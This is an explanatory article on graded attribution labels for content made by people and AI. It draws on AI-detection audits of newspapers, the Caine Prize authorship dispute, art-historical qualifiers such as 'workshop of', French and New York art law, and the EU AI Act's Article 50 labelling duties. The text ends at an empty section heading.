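# Graded attribution labels for content made by people and AI

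## The problem of labelling content of mixed or unknown origin

A graded attribution label shows how people and AI systems made a text, picture or recording, or how sure the labeller is of that, on a scale with more than two steps. The label most readers have seen has only two steps, since a work is either marked "AI-generated" or left unmarked. Long before computers, art historians were also sometimes unsure who had made a work, and they put fixed terms such as "workshop of" before a painter's name when the evidence did not support the name alone.

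The two-step label has become hard to apply because so much published work now has some AI in it. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 online articles from the summer of 2025, published by 1,528 newspapers, through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged about 9 percent of them as partly or wholly AI-written. Two members of the team built Pangram, and the team treats the results as a detector's output rather than as proof about any one article. Even half the flagged number would be thousands of articles in one summer.

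A yes-or-no label for AI authorship fails on content of mixed or unknown origin. If a person and an AI both contributed, neither answer is right, even for a labeller who watched the whole process. If the origin is unknown, one of the answers may well be right, but the labeller cannot tell which.

### Basic terms

*Provenance* is the history of an item, including who or what made it, when, and what happened to it afterwards. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, defines it more narrowly in its ruling *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) as "the verifiable history of a digital asset". The wider definition is more useful here because every item has a history, but often nobody can verify it. *Attribution* is a judgement, based on whatever part of that history survives, about whether to credit the work to a person, an AI system or both. *Disclosure* means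 telling the audience about AI's part in the work. An author can know the full provenance and disclose none of it, or can disclose something false.

A *signed record* is information about a file's origin and edits that travels with the file under a digital signature, so that later changes to it can be detected. A *watermark* is a pattern in the content itself that a machine can read but people do not notice. In *forensic detection*, a program or a practised reader infers from features of the text or image that AI had a part in it, without needing a signed record or watermark. Pangram is one such program.

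A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of content without AI involvement that it wrongly flags. Russell and colleagues estimated this rate for Pangram using opinion pieces that three national newspapers published before December 2022. These pieces should contain practically no AI writing, because ChatGPT had only just appeared. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029, or 0.10 percent.

The *base rate* is the share of AI-made content in the pool an item comes from. It affects how likely a flag is to be correct. In the summer of 2025, the detector Pangram flagged 0.71 percent of the news articles and 4.56 percent of the opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. Suppose it falsely flags one in a thousand human-written pieces in both groups. Among 10,000 news articles, about 10 of the 71 flags would then be false, or about one in seven. Among 10,000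 opinion pieces, about 10 of the 456 flags would be false, or fewer than one in forty.

### When the work is mixed

In 2024 Meta began labelling pictures "Made with AI" if their files carried industry-standard markers of AI use. Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken with a camera. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by the photography site PetaPixel, in which using Photoshop's generative fill tool on even a "tiny speck" of a photo triggered the label. Meta said that minor retouching with AI had left the markers in the files, and it changed the wording to "AI info".

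The markers in PetaPixel's tests accurately recorded that AI had edited the pictures, but Meta then labelled the pictures as made by AI. The new wording drops that false claim. However, it applies equally to a photograph with one retouched speck and an entirely AI-generated image, so readers learn little from it.

Text has the same problem, but the proportions are harder to see. Of the 17,059 recent articles that Pangram flagged, it classed 42.7 percent as mixed, meaning that some segments looked human-written and others looked AI-written. Among flagged opinion pieces at the three national newspapers, the mixed share was 86.5 percent. Russell and colleagues stress that these results don't show how AI was used in a mixed article. A reporter may have written the draft and used AI to smooth some paragraphs, or may have had AI write the draft and then added quotations.

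*More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) divides news production into stages from the first idea to publication. It treats an AI-written headline as a small contribution, whereas an AI-written first draft shifts much of the authorship to AI. The paper also cites earlier research in which readers who saw "AI-generated" on a headline assumed that no person had contributed. The label therefore overstates AI's part in mixed work, but leaving it off hides information that, in other surveys the paper cites, readers want even when a person has reviewed the text.

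A platform can try to make the two-step label workable by setting a threshold below which edits don't require a label. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that since 2 December 2026 Meta has required a label on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, but has exempted images with minimal edits. That would exempt the photographer who retouched a speck. Someone still has to decide which edits count as minimal, and two pictures just on either side of the threshold will carry opposite labels.

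### When the history is unknown

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 with his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, an article by Vauhini Vara in *The Atlantic* suggested that AI had written it. According to Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, Pangram had flagged the entire story except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI.

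The prize's trustees reviewed the matter for a month. Their statement, on the Caine Prize's *Press* page, describes interviews with the author, the judges and the magazine that first ran the story. An independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The author and the magazine supplied documents that traced the story from April to June 2025. The trustees found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story. They let the award stand and said that detection tools alone "are not a reliable basis for determining authorship".

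*The Atlantic* defended its article in a reply that appears in NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). The magazine pointed out that the same detector had rated the stories of all 25 previous winners as fully human, and argued that raising the possibility that the tool was right was therefore in the public interest. The comparison is some evidence for the tool, because a detector that often misread this kind of fiction would probably have misread some of the earlier winners too. But 25 correct readings cannot rule out an error rate as high as one in ten, and Russell and colleagues measured their much lower rate on newspaper opinion pieces, not short stories.

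An outsider therefore has a detector score on one side and drafts, timestamps and interviews on the other. The score is an inference from the finished text, whereas the drafts are evidence of a person working over time. That bears more directly on how the text was written, so the trustees had good reason to give the drafts more weight. Neither is a full record of how each sentence was produced. A yes-or-no label can't convey this mixed evidence. Labelling the text "AI-generated" would mean accepting the detector's result over the drafts, and a byline alone wouldn't show that anyone had investigated.

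Two other literary prizes faced similar accusations in 2026. The Commonwealth Foundation reviewed the winner of its short story award and concluded that the allegations were unfounded. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt investigated a longlisted novel and removed it from the list, although its author denied using AI.

### Who has to label, and what a wrong label costs

The parties who face this decision differ mostly in what they can find out. A newspaper or book publisher can question the author before publication, though few newspapers seem to have rules for doing so. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 7 disclosed AI use and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on it. A literary competition can ask for drafts, and from 2027 the Caine Prize will require an AI declaration from publishers who submit stories and from every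 shortlisted writer. A school can ask too, but the pupil may have kept no drafts and has a grade at stake. An archive often has nobody left to ask and holds copies that lost their metadata years earlier. The law requires only some of these parties to label content.

Platforms handle too much content to question the people who post it. At the time of the Oversight Board's ruling, Meta could automatically attach its "AI Info" label only to still images, by reading their metadata. It relied on users to declare AI use in video and audio. Stronger warnings required a decision by Meta's policy staff.

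In June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. Six users reported the video, but no one at Meta reviewed it, and it drew more than 700,000 views. The Board ruled that Meta should have labelled it as high-risk AI content. During later crises in Iran and Venezuela, the Board saw people pass off AI-generated material as authentic and also dismiss authentic material as fabricated. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) reports that Instagram labels some real photos as AI and leaves some synthetic ones unlabelled.

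Even a correct label can mislead someone who takes "AI-generated" to mean "this did not happen". For example, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack was real, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated.

A wrong label can damage an author's reputation. Kundizeza told NPR that he had feared for his career, and that some people still believe the Pangram result even though the prize cleared him. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), a study with 261 participants, found that readers think less of an author after learning that AI was involved. On Meta's platforms, a flag for undisclosed AI also reduces a post's reach until its creator declares AI use or asks for a review, so a real photograph that is wrongly flagged reaches fewer people.

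The risk may be greater for some writers than for others. NPR notes that all the writers accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the pattern racism. A 2023 study by a Stanford researcher found that many detectors consistently misclassified samples by non-native writers of English. The study predates Pangram, and most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. Even a detector that works equally well for all writers would produce a skewed set of accusations if people used it mainly on the work of certain groups.

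### A newspaper case

In an invented case, an outside contributor sends a newspaper a 1,200-word opinion article and a photograph to run with it. The photograph has a signed record showing that a camera captured it and that AI was then used to edit one area. The text has no metadata, and its author says that AI only "polished" it. Nobody at the newspaper has yet run a detector on the article or asked for drafts, and the opinion editor has to decide what to print beside each item.

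The edited area of a photo may have held a speck of dust or a person. An author could in good faith call a human draft "polished" whether a program corrected some commas or rewrote every sentence. An editor may also know that guest writers made up most of the authors with flagged opinion pieces in the audit by Russell and colleagues, while veteran columnists had almost none, but this pattern across a group does not settle what a particular author did.

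A label on the photograph or the article can show who did what (its *contribution grade*), how sure the newspaper is of that (its *certainty grade*), and what evidence the newspaper is relying on (its *evidence basis*). The evidence may be a signed record, a watermark, the maker's own declaration or forensic detection.

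## How art history grades uncertain authorship

Cataloguers call terms such as "workshop of" *attribution qualifiers*. "Workshop of Rubens" means a picture made in his workshop, while "after Rubens" means a copy of his work, perhaps made long after his death. Oosterlinck and Radermecker (2021) point out in *Regulation or Reputation?* that dealers and auctioneers were already printing such phrases in sale catalogues in the eighteenth century.

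### The seven terms

Museums, librarians and auction houses publish their own definitions, and nobody has the authority to standardize them. The table gives the meanings that most of them share. It draws mainly on three sources: the cataloguing standard of the Getty, an arts institution in Los Angeles; ARLIS/NA's *Attribution Qualifiers for Artists’ Names*, a list that North American art librarians drew up around 2005; and *What Are Attribution Terms?*, a guide for buyers from the auctioneer Lyon & Turnbull.

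| Term | Who made the work | Where | When | How sure the cataloguer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "By", or the name alone | The named artist | Not stated | In the artist's working life | Certain, or nearly so |
| "Attributed to" | Probably the named artist | Not stated | In the artist's working life | Some doubt |
| "Studio of", "workshop of" | An unnamed pupil or assistant | In the artist's workshop | While the workshop was active | Not stated |
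| "Circle of" | An unnamed associate | Near the artist, outside the workshop | In the artist's lifetime | Not stated |
| "Follower of" | An unnamed artist working in the style | Anywhere | In the artist's lifetime or later | Not stated |
| "Manner of" | An unnamed imitator of the style | Anywhere | Usually later | Not stated |
| "After" | A copyist of a known work | Anywhere | Any time | Not stated |

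Even an artist's name without a qualifier means different things in different places. In the Getty's standard, it indicates that the work's owner and most or all scholars consider the attribution certain. At Lyon & Turnbull, it indicates the auction house's opinion. A disputed picture can therefore meet one definition but not the other. Oosterlinck and Radermecker mention the *Salvator Mundi*, which was auctioned as Leonardo da Vinci's own work although experts seriously disagreed about the attribution.

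"Attributed to" is harder to interpret because sources define it differently. Lyon & Turnbull uses it for high confidence that falls short of certainty. The Getty uses it for "minor to moderate uncertainty", with "probably by" for a slightly stronger case and "possibly by" for a much weaker one, though readers may not interpret these distinctions as the Getty intends. In an American auction catalogue's *Glossary of Terms*, the phrase means that the style supports the artist's name but leaves "some question" about who made the work. In Cornell College's *Glossary*, which accompanies a catalogue of old master drawings, it marks an attribution that the catalogue's author considers correct, even if style is the only evidence. The catalogue uses "ascribed to" for traditional attributions that inspire little confidence. A reader who applies the auction meaning to the Cornell catalogue will doubt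 drawings that its author considers genuine.

A cataloguer who labels a work "workshop of" claims that it was made in the artist's workshop, but not that the artist made it. The Cornell catalogue requires that a pupil or assistant made the work under the master's supervision, while the Getty requires only that supervision was probable. The Leiden Collection's *Workshop of / studio of* also covers work that a pupil produced independently of the master, which the Cornell definition excludes. "Workshop" and "studio" differ by period, not by closeness to the artist, but the Getty dates the end of the workshop period to the mid-seventeenth century and ARLIS/NA to the nineteenth.

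The Getty uses "circle of" for an unknown contemporary who had probably been in touch with the named artist. Lyon & Turnbull include pupils in the circle, whereas a New York dealer's guide, Rehs Galleries' *How To Safely Navigate The Art Market* (2024), treats a direct student as unlikely. "Follower of" suggests imitation, but sources disagree about when the follower lived. The Getty uses it for someone who lived in the named artist's time or shortly afterwards, and ARLIS/NA's definition allows for someone who lived later. Lyon & Turnbull use it only for someone who lived later and had no direct connection to the artist.

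The glossaries also differ on how "circle of" and "follower of" rank. Cornell College expressly places "circle of" closer to the master, and Lyon & Turnbull's definitions imply the same order. The Getty keeps both terms in one group and lists "follower of" first. It defines a follower as someone who works strongly under the influence of the artist's style, while a member of the circle may only have known the artist. The order depends on whether closeness means style or personal contact, and a cataloguer who uses both terms should tell readers which kind of closeness is meant.

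The labels furthest from the artist's own hand are "manner of", which means the work resembles the artist's, and "after", which means it copies a particular work. The Getty also uses "copyist of" for a deliberate imitation of an artist's style that reproduces no known work. ARLIS/NA redirects cataloguers from "copyist of" to "after", although its definition of "after" requires a known original. A newly invented figure in the style of the sculptor Rodin would be "copyist of Rodin" under the Getty's system and "after Rodin" under ARLIS/NA's. A work labelled "after" can be by a well-known artist, as in one of the Getty's examples, a painting by Rubens after Titian.

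### Relationship and doubt in one phrase

Only the top two of the seven terms are about doubt. The other five describe a relationship between an unknown maker and a known artist, although the list looks like a single scale from certain to doubtful. A cataloguer who is quite sure that an assistant painted a picture will write "workshop of", but a cautious cataloguer who suspects the master painted it may write the same. Readers can't tell from the label alone which of these the cataloguer believed.

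The Getty defines the qualifier as an expression of certainty, though most of the terms on its list hardly fit that definition. Its standard does let cataloguers record doubt separately from how the work's maker was related to a named artist. They can stack qualifiers, as in "attributed to pupil of Theophanes the Greek", where "pupil of" gives the relationship and "attributed to" the doubt about it. A separate field, *extent*, records which part of the work each person contributed, such as the design or the figures. One sample record names Euphronios as the potter of a vase and attributes its painting to Onesimos, so the doubt applies to the painting alone. Recording shares separately from certainty is the most useful practice that AI labels can borrow from art cataloguing.

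Linked Art, a data model for digital museum records, has a special way to record a picture in the "style of Rembrandt". Naming Rembrandt as the maker would be false, but someone searching for Rembrandt should still find the picture. In the model, the phrase is a judgement that a curator may change when evidence of the real maker appears.

Data from a large archive show what happens when the two scales are mixed. Di Lenardo and Guhennec (2024), in *The hidden order in the grammar of artistic attribution*, studied the photographic archive of the Cini Foundation in Venice, where curators had mounted photographs of artworks on cards and typed or written an artist's name on each. The researchers digitised the cards and matched the names to a standard list of artists, which gave them usable data on 176,729 items. They found 26 different qualifiers and consolidated them into 18. The most common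 was a plain question mark after the artist's name.

They then sorted the qualifiers into two groups. "Contact" qualifiers indicate that the artist or close associates were involved in making the work, and "neighbour" qualifiers indicate a maker further removed in time or space. Among artists with more than 100 works, sculptors had the highest shares of contact qualifiers, led by Antonio Rizzo at 76 percent and Orazio Marinali at 46 percent. Most of the artists with the highest neighbour shares were fourteenth-century Florentines, including Agnolo Gaddi at 21 percent and Giotto at 20 percent.

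Di Lenardo and Guhennec infer that the sculptors ran busy workshops with a lot of serial production. That is plausible, but the contact group includes uncertain attributions as well as workshop pieces, so Rizzo's 76 percent could also mean that scholars are unsure which sculptures he carved. And the cards come from one archive with a strong Venetian bias, so the figures reflect its curators' habits as much as the artists'.

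### Rubens's workshop

Peter Paul Rubens ran one of the largest and best organised workshops of the Baroque period, and its paintings cannot be simply divided into the master's work and his assistants'. Assistants often painted large parts of a picture from his design. Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues (2025) describe in *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution* how Rubens kept for himself the invention, the most difficult passages or the final corrections. Some assistants, such as Anthony van Dyck and Jacob Jordaens, were major painters themselves. The workshop also produced replicas under his supervision, and pupils and later imitators made looser copies.

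Rubens could be precise about how much of a painting was his own when a customer required it. In April 1618 he offered a group of paintings to Sir Dudley Carleton, the English ambassador at The Hague, in exchange for antique sculptures. In his letter he listed each picture's price and his share in the work. *Daniel in the Lions' Den*, priced at 600 florins, was entirely his. He had painted all of *Prometheus Bound* except the eagle, which was by Frans Snyders. A pupil had begun a *Last Judgement* based on a larger version, and Rubens promised to retouch all of it so that it would pass as an original.

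Carleton chose the originals from Rubens's list. Rubens replied that the rest were not mere copies, because he had retouched them so well that one could hardly tell them from his own work. He was selling the paintings, so he had good reason to rate his retouching highly. Still, his list identifies who did which part, which a modern label such as "workshop of Rubens" does not.

Art historians have long debated whether a painting from Rubens's studio counts as *autograph*, meaning by the artist's own hand, if he invented the composition and others carried out most of it. Some would reserve "workshop" for pictures in which assistants painted most of the visible surface. According to Afifi and colleagues, researchers since the mid-twentieth century have increasingly described authorship in the studio as a continuum. X-rays and studies of the underdrawing can show how a picture developed, but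 they rarely identify the assistant who painted it. Part of the difficulty also lies in the question itself, because modern ideas of originality do not fit well with seventeenth-century practice, in which buyers expected a master to delegate.

### The Rembrandt Research Project

In 1968 a group of Dutch art historians, the Rembrandt Research Project, set out to decide which of the many paintings attributed to Rembrandt were his. Members travelled in pairs to examine the paintings, and they also used X-rays, paint samples and tree-ring dating of wooden panels. The first three volumes of their catalogue, *A Corpus of Rembrandt Paintings*, appeared in 1982, 1986 and 1989 and sorted the paintings into three classes. Class A held the paintings the team accepted as Rembrandt's, class B those it could not decide on, and class C those it rejected.

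Scientific tests dated most of the doubtful pictures to Rembrandt's own century, although the team had expected them to expose many later imitations and forgeries. Many of the pictures seemed to come from his workshop, where his pupils used the same panels, canvases and pigments as he did. The team therefore could not tell the pupils' work from his by the materials, and often had to decide by style. The early team assumed that Rembrandt's style had developed fairly consistently, and tended to put pictures that did not fit the expected development in class C.

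Class B, the only class for uncertain attributions, stayed small. The scheme also had no class for a painting that Rembrandt began and a pupil finished, or the reverse. In 1993 the four older members withdrew, and Ernst van de Wetering, who had joined as an assistant, took over. He considered the classes too rigid and dropped them from the fourth volume, published in 2005. From then on the project argued each case at length, asking whether independent kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion.

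In the final volume, published in 2014, van de Wetering reattributed about 70 paintings to Rembrandt that earlier scholars, including members of his own project, had doubted or rejected. Other specialists dispute some of these decisions, but the scale of the revision suggests that class C implied more certainty than the evidence supported. A museum that relabelled its Rembrandt based only on that letter could not tell how close the decision had been.

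### Scores from image classifiers

Several groups have since trained computers to judge authorship from photographs of paintings. Afifi and colleagues trained a neural network on securely attributed works by Rubens and comparison works, then applied it to disputed pictures such as *Samson and Delilah*. They reported high accuracy and present the network as an aid to art historians. In 2025 a commercial service went further, giving a version of Caravaggio's *The Lute Player* from Badminton House, an English country house, a score of 85.7 percent in favour of Caravaggio.

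Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can't tell you*, an essay by the art historian Kiersten Thamm, explains that this number measures how strongly a picture resembles one group of pictures rather than another. A classifier of this kind learns to separate the groups from examples that people have already labelled. Its score is not the probability that Caravaggio painted the canvas, so it is not a more exact form of "attributed to". Neural networks can also produce high scores that do not match how often they are right.

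Thamm also discusses a study of Raphael by Hassan Ugail and colleagues. They trained their system on 49 accepted Raphaels and 49 works by other artists, and it classified 98 percent of the validation examples correctly. When they tried it on the *Madonna della Rosa*, where scholars had long suspected help from the workshop, most of the picture matched Raphael but the face of Joseph did not. This result is useful because it identifies a specific part of the painting and agrees with the existing suspicion. But the comparison group consisted of selected works by other named painters, so the system may still be poor at telling Raphael from his best assistant, which is the distinction the term "workshop of" depends on.

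Another weakness is that the training labels come from the same scholars whose disagreements the computer is supposed to settle. If some of the accepted works are misattributed, the system learns the mistake. It may also pick up irrelevant clues, such as the lighting one museum uses for its photographs. The Raphael team says that a full authentication also needs evidence of provenance, materials and condition. A score can be part of that evidence, but it does not fit naturally on the scale of qualifiers, because it measures resemblance and each qualifier is a claim about the work's history.

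### Definitions with legal force

For a long time, buyers relied on each seller's own conventions. Christie's and Sotheby's showed how confident they were in an attribution by the way they wrote the artist's name, a code that inexperienced buyers could easily miss. In the late 1970s they replaced it with a scale of explicit qualifiers. France made a very similar scale law by a decree of 3 March 1981. Traders call it the Marcus decree after Claude-Gérard Marcus, a member of parliament and expert in old paintings who complained in 1974 that vague terms let dishonest sellers pass off copies as old works.

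A scandal over a 1968 auction helped his case. That February, a painting that its owners' family had long believed to be by Nicolas Poussin was sold as "school of Carracci". The French state used its right of first refusal to buy it for 2,200 francs, and a year later the Louvre exhibited it as a Poussin. The owners sued, and after years of litigation the courts annulled the sale because the owners had been mistaken about what they were selling. Cautious labels can also do harm, as this one did by leading the owners to sell a Poussin as a lesser work.

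The French experts' association CNE (2025) reprints the decree with a commentary by the lawyer Alexis Fournol. Its articles attach a different guarantee to each term:

- "By" or "of" before an artist's name guarantees that the artist is the author. So does the name directly followed by the title.
- "Attributed to" guarantees that the work dates from the artist's productive period and that "serious presumptions" point to the artist as the likely author.
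- "Workshop of" guarantees that someone made the work in the master's workshop or under his direction. If a family workshop kept one name for generations, the seller must add the period.
- "School of" an artist guarantees that the maker was the artist's pupil, was known to be under his influence or benefited from his technique. The work must date from the artist's lifetime or less than fifty years after his death.
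- "In the taste of", "style", "manner of", "genre of", "after" and "in the fashion of" carry no particular guarantee of artist, date or school.

The decree's list does not include "circle of" or "follower of", so French buyers must rely on the seller's own glossary for those terms. The decree also treats a statement that a work bears an artist's signature as a guarantee of authorship, unless the seller expressly reserves the question of authenticity. In the American auction glossary, however, "bears signature" means that the signature is not the artist's.

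New York defines attribution labels in *N.Y. Arts and Cultural Affairs Law Section 13.01* (Public.Law), which applies when an art merchant sells a work to someone outside the trade and supplies a certificate of authenticity or a similar document. Naming an author "without any limiting words" means unequivocally that this person made the work. "Attributed to" means the work dates from the author's period and is attributed to him, but is not certainly by him. "School of" means a pupil or close follower of the author, not the author himself, made the work in the same period. For any other term, courts look to the customs of the trade at the time and place of the sale.

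The two legal definitions of "attributed to" protect buyers differently. A French seller must have serious grounds for naming the artist, while a New York seller guarantees only that the work dates from the artist's period, not that the artist had a part in it. Definitions of "school of" differ even more. A picture painted thirty years after the master's death by an admirer who never met the master can meet the French definition but not New York's, which requires a work from the master's own period. The Getty's definition contradicts New York's because it applies "school of" to an artist who is *not* known to be a pupil or direct follower.

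Fixed definitions do not ensure that sellers will apply them. On its *Marcus Decree* page, the French auctioneer Maurice Auction tells buyers that "school of" carries no guarantee of the attribution, but omits the decree's guarantee of influence and date. The sanctions are also weak. The decree's fines cover sellers who refuse a buyer an itemised invoice and makers of reproductions who fail to mark them. A seller who misuses "attributed to" risks a civil claim from the buyer rather than a fine. In *Amendement N° 9 Rect*, Clément and Balligand (2011) proposed putting the definitions into a statute and extending the fines to breaches of any of them, but the text that CNE reprinted in 2025 still has the narrower rule.

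Oosterlinck and Radermecker tested whether the decree had changed what sellers wrote. They collected records of 11,710 auction sales of fifteenth- and sixteenth-century Flemish paintings, held between 1972 and 2015. In France, the share sold under an artist's name alone was 29 percent before the decree and 27 percent after it, which is not a statistically significant difference. In the United Kingdom, which had no such law, the share fell from 87 percent to 29 percent.

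Much of the British fall is probably due to the new scales at Christie's and Sotheby's, one of which was in use by 1979. Some of the best pictures also moved to New York in those years. French sellers seem to have been cautious already, perhaps because of the Poussin affair. The one visible improvement in France was in provenance. None of the 252 lots from before the decree came with any, while about 9 percent of the later ones did. But auction houses everywhere were improving their catalogues at the time, so the decree accounts for only part of the increase.

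### What the seller guarantees

Auction houses present even their firmest attributions as opinions. Under Christie's *Conditions of Sale* (2026), everything the firm says about a lot, including the artist and the period, is opinion, and buyers should not rely on it as fact. The firm also says that it does not do the in-depth research that professional historians do. Christie's *Conditions of Sale* (2024) rule out any guarantee about the nature of a lot apart from a separate authenticity warranty, which covers the heading of the catalogue entry unless the heading has a qualifier such as "attributed to" or "studio of". The warranty is therefore little help to a buyer who learns that the artist had nothing to do with an "attributed to" picture.

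Under New York law, a merchant who has given a written warranty cannot cancel it with a general disclaimer. The disclaimer must be conspicuous and separate from the warranty, and it must specify which facts the seller takes no responsibility for. Even then, it has no effect if the work proves to be a counterfeit and the description did not clearly say so, or if the information was false at the time of sale.

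The weak guarantee behind "attributed to" makes the phrase attractive to careless sellers. Rehs Galleries complain that experts once kept it for works that proper research had shown were more than likely by the artist, but that smaller auctions now use it for pictures with no visible connection to the artist. Rehs is a dealer that competes with those auctions, and it gives no count of cases. Its complaint is still easy to believe because, as Oosterlinck and Radermecker note, research on a cheap picture can cost more than the picture will sell for, while sellers can print a famous name for free.

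Such use would break the French rule, which requires serious grounds, and Fournol calls attaching a prestigious name arbitrarily a grave breach of the seller's duty of loyalty. It could also break New York's rule if the picture does not date from the artist's period. But a buyer would have to notice the problem and then decide that a small purchase was worth a lawsuit.

### What buyers pay

Prices also differ between broad grades in the sales that Oosterlinck and Radermecker collected. The table gives median hammer prices for the years after 1981, in 2015 US dollars. Each discount is relative to the median for paintings sold under the artist's name alone.

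| Market | Sales | Artist's name alone | Name with a qualifier | Only place and period, such as "Flemish school, 16th century" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3,455 | $101,116 | $16,123 (84% lower) | $21,578 (79% lower) |
| United States | 1,215 | $98,415 | $19,643 (80% lower) | $25,479 (74% lower) |
| France | 1,151 | $56,171 | $16,677 (70% lower) | $15,678 (72% lower) |
| Other European countries | 3,564 | $37,055 | $12,572 (66% lower) | $13,978 (62% lower) |

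These prices reflect more than the wording of the attribution. A painting by a master's own hand is usually also a better painting, and the comparison doesn't adjust for quality, size or condition. The middle group covers everything from "attributed to" to the most distant qualifiers, so the figures can't show how much a picture loses in price at each step.

Buyers depart from the ladder in one respect. Outside France, paintings with no artist's name had a higher median price than paintings with a qualified name. Oosterlinck and Radermecker take similar results in average prices as a sign that some buyers value quality above attribution. A fine panel labelled "Flemish school" can evidently compete on price with a dull one labelled "follower of" a famous painter.

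In Britain before 1981, paintings sold under an artist's name alone had a median price of $20,212, below the $29,242 for those with a qualifier, though the latter group included only 102 sales. Since 87 percent of the lots carried a plain name, bidders can have learned very little from it. Once sellers began using plain names for fewer than a third of the lots, the median price of paintings with them rose fivefold. Part of that rise reflects a stronger market for the best pictures, but Oosterlinck and Radermecker also credit the stricter use of artists' names.

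## What the law requires a label to say

French and New York art law attach a different guarantee to each attribution term. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the publishers of certain content to disclose that AI generated or manipulated it, but they may use the same label for a photograph with one altered face as for an invented scene. A voluntary EU code encourages them to be more precise. Chinese law requires grades, but they reflect how strong the evidence of AI involvement is, not how much the AI did.

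### Providers mark, deployers disclose

Article 50 divides labelling duties between the *provider*, which supplies an AI system under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses one professionally under its own authority. A company that sells an image generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes pictures with it is a deployer. A company that builds a generator for its own campaigns is both. People who use AI only for private purposes have no duty to label what they make.

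A provider must put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images, video and text that its AI system produces, and must give people a way to detect that mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count content that mixes human and AI material as synthetic, so mixed work needs the mark too. Providers don't have to record the content's full history, so a mark can comply with the law by showing that AI was involved without showing how much it contributed.

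Deployers must tell the audience that AI was used when they publish a deepfake or a text meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools when they first encounter the content, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

Under the Act, a deepfake is a picture, recording or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, things, places or events, and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic depiction of a person who never lived can count. An AI-altered picture of two real footballers outside a stadium-like building is a deepfake, but an AI-generated sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone. Evidently artistic, satirical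 or fictional works still need a disclosure, but the deployer may place it where it does not spoil the work.

For text, "public interest" covers politics, health, science, the economy and much else, but not fiction. A short story like the Caine Prize winner "The Blue Fighter" would need no label under this rule even if AI had written all of it.

A platform that only hosts other people's posts is not a deployer, so Article 50 does not oblige Meta to label what its users upload. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the providers' marks. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, lists prominent marking of deceptively realistic images, audio and video among the measures the largest platforms may take against systemic risks.

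### Dates, fines and legal weight

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave providers more time to start marking the output of systems that were already on the market. That extension ended on 2 December 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Deployers got no extension and have had to disclose since August.

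Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 or text published before that date, so archives don't have to search their holdings. For text, the date of publication counts, so the rule covers text that AI wrote in July and a website published in September.

Authorities can fine an offending company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

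Most of the detail on what the duties cover comes from the Commission's guidelines. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, shortly before the duties began, but its covering communication (European Commission, 2026) put off formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The web page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) carried the translations by 5 November. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) lists their publication in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November as C/2026/6005, so formal adoption is now complete. The guidelines are still not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

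### Edited pictures and polished text

Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, or of changes that do not substantially alter the material a user puts in or its meaning. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Content | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Removing dust spots from a dirty lens, or red-eye from a flash | Removing or inserting a person so that the picture's meaning changes |
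| Text | Correcting grammar, or minor stylistic polishing | Summarising a text, or rewriting it so that style, structure and meaning change |

The retouched speck that earned photographers a "Made with AI" label in 2024 would most likely fall on the exempt side.

Whether an edited picture also needs a visible label depends on how the edit affects its apparent authenticity. The European Commission says that removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor an edit to create a deepfake. It also warns that substantial background edits to a journalistic image may mislead viewers if they go beyond standard editorial practice. The same edit could therefore require a label in a newspaper but not in an advertisement.

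For text, the boundary is less clear. Under the Commission's definition, an edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially affects the meaning, style *or* intent. But the Commission's example of rewriting that needs a mark involves changes to style, structure *and* meaning. Suppose a program rewrites every sentence of an article in smoother prose but keeps the argument. The result needs a mark under the definition, but the example leaves room to argue that it doesn't.

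An unreviewed AI translation of a news article may need a visible label even though it needs no machine-readable mark. The provider's duty to mark AI output has an exception for standard editing, and the European Commission lists AI translation among the edits it covers. The deployer's duty to label text has no matching exception. The Commission also lists an AI translation among the texts that need no label, but the reason is that a person reviewed it.

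### When an editor's review replaces the label

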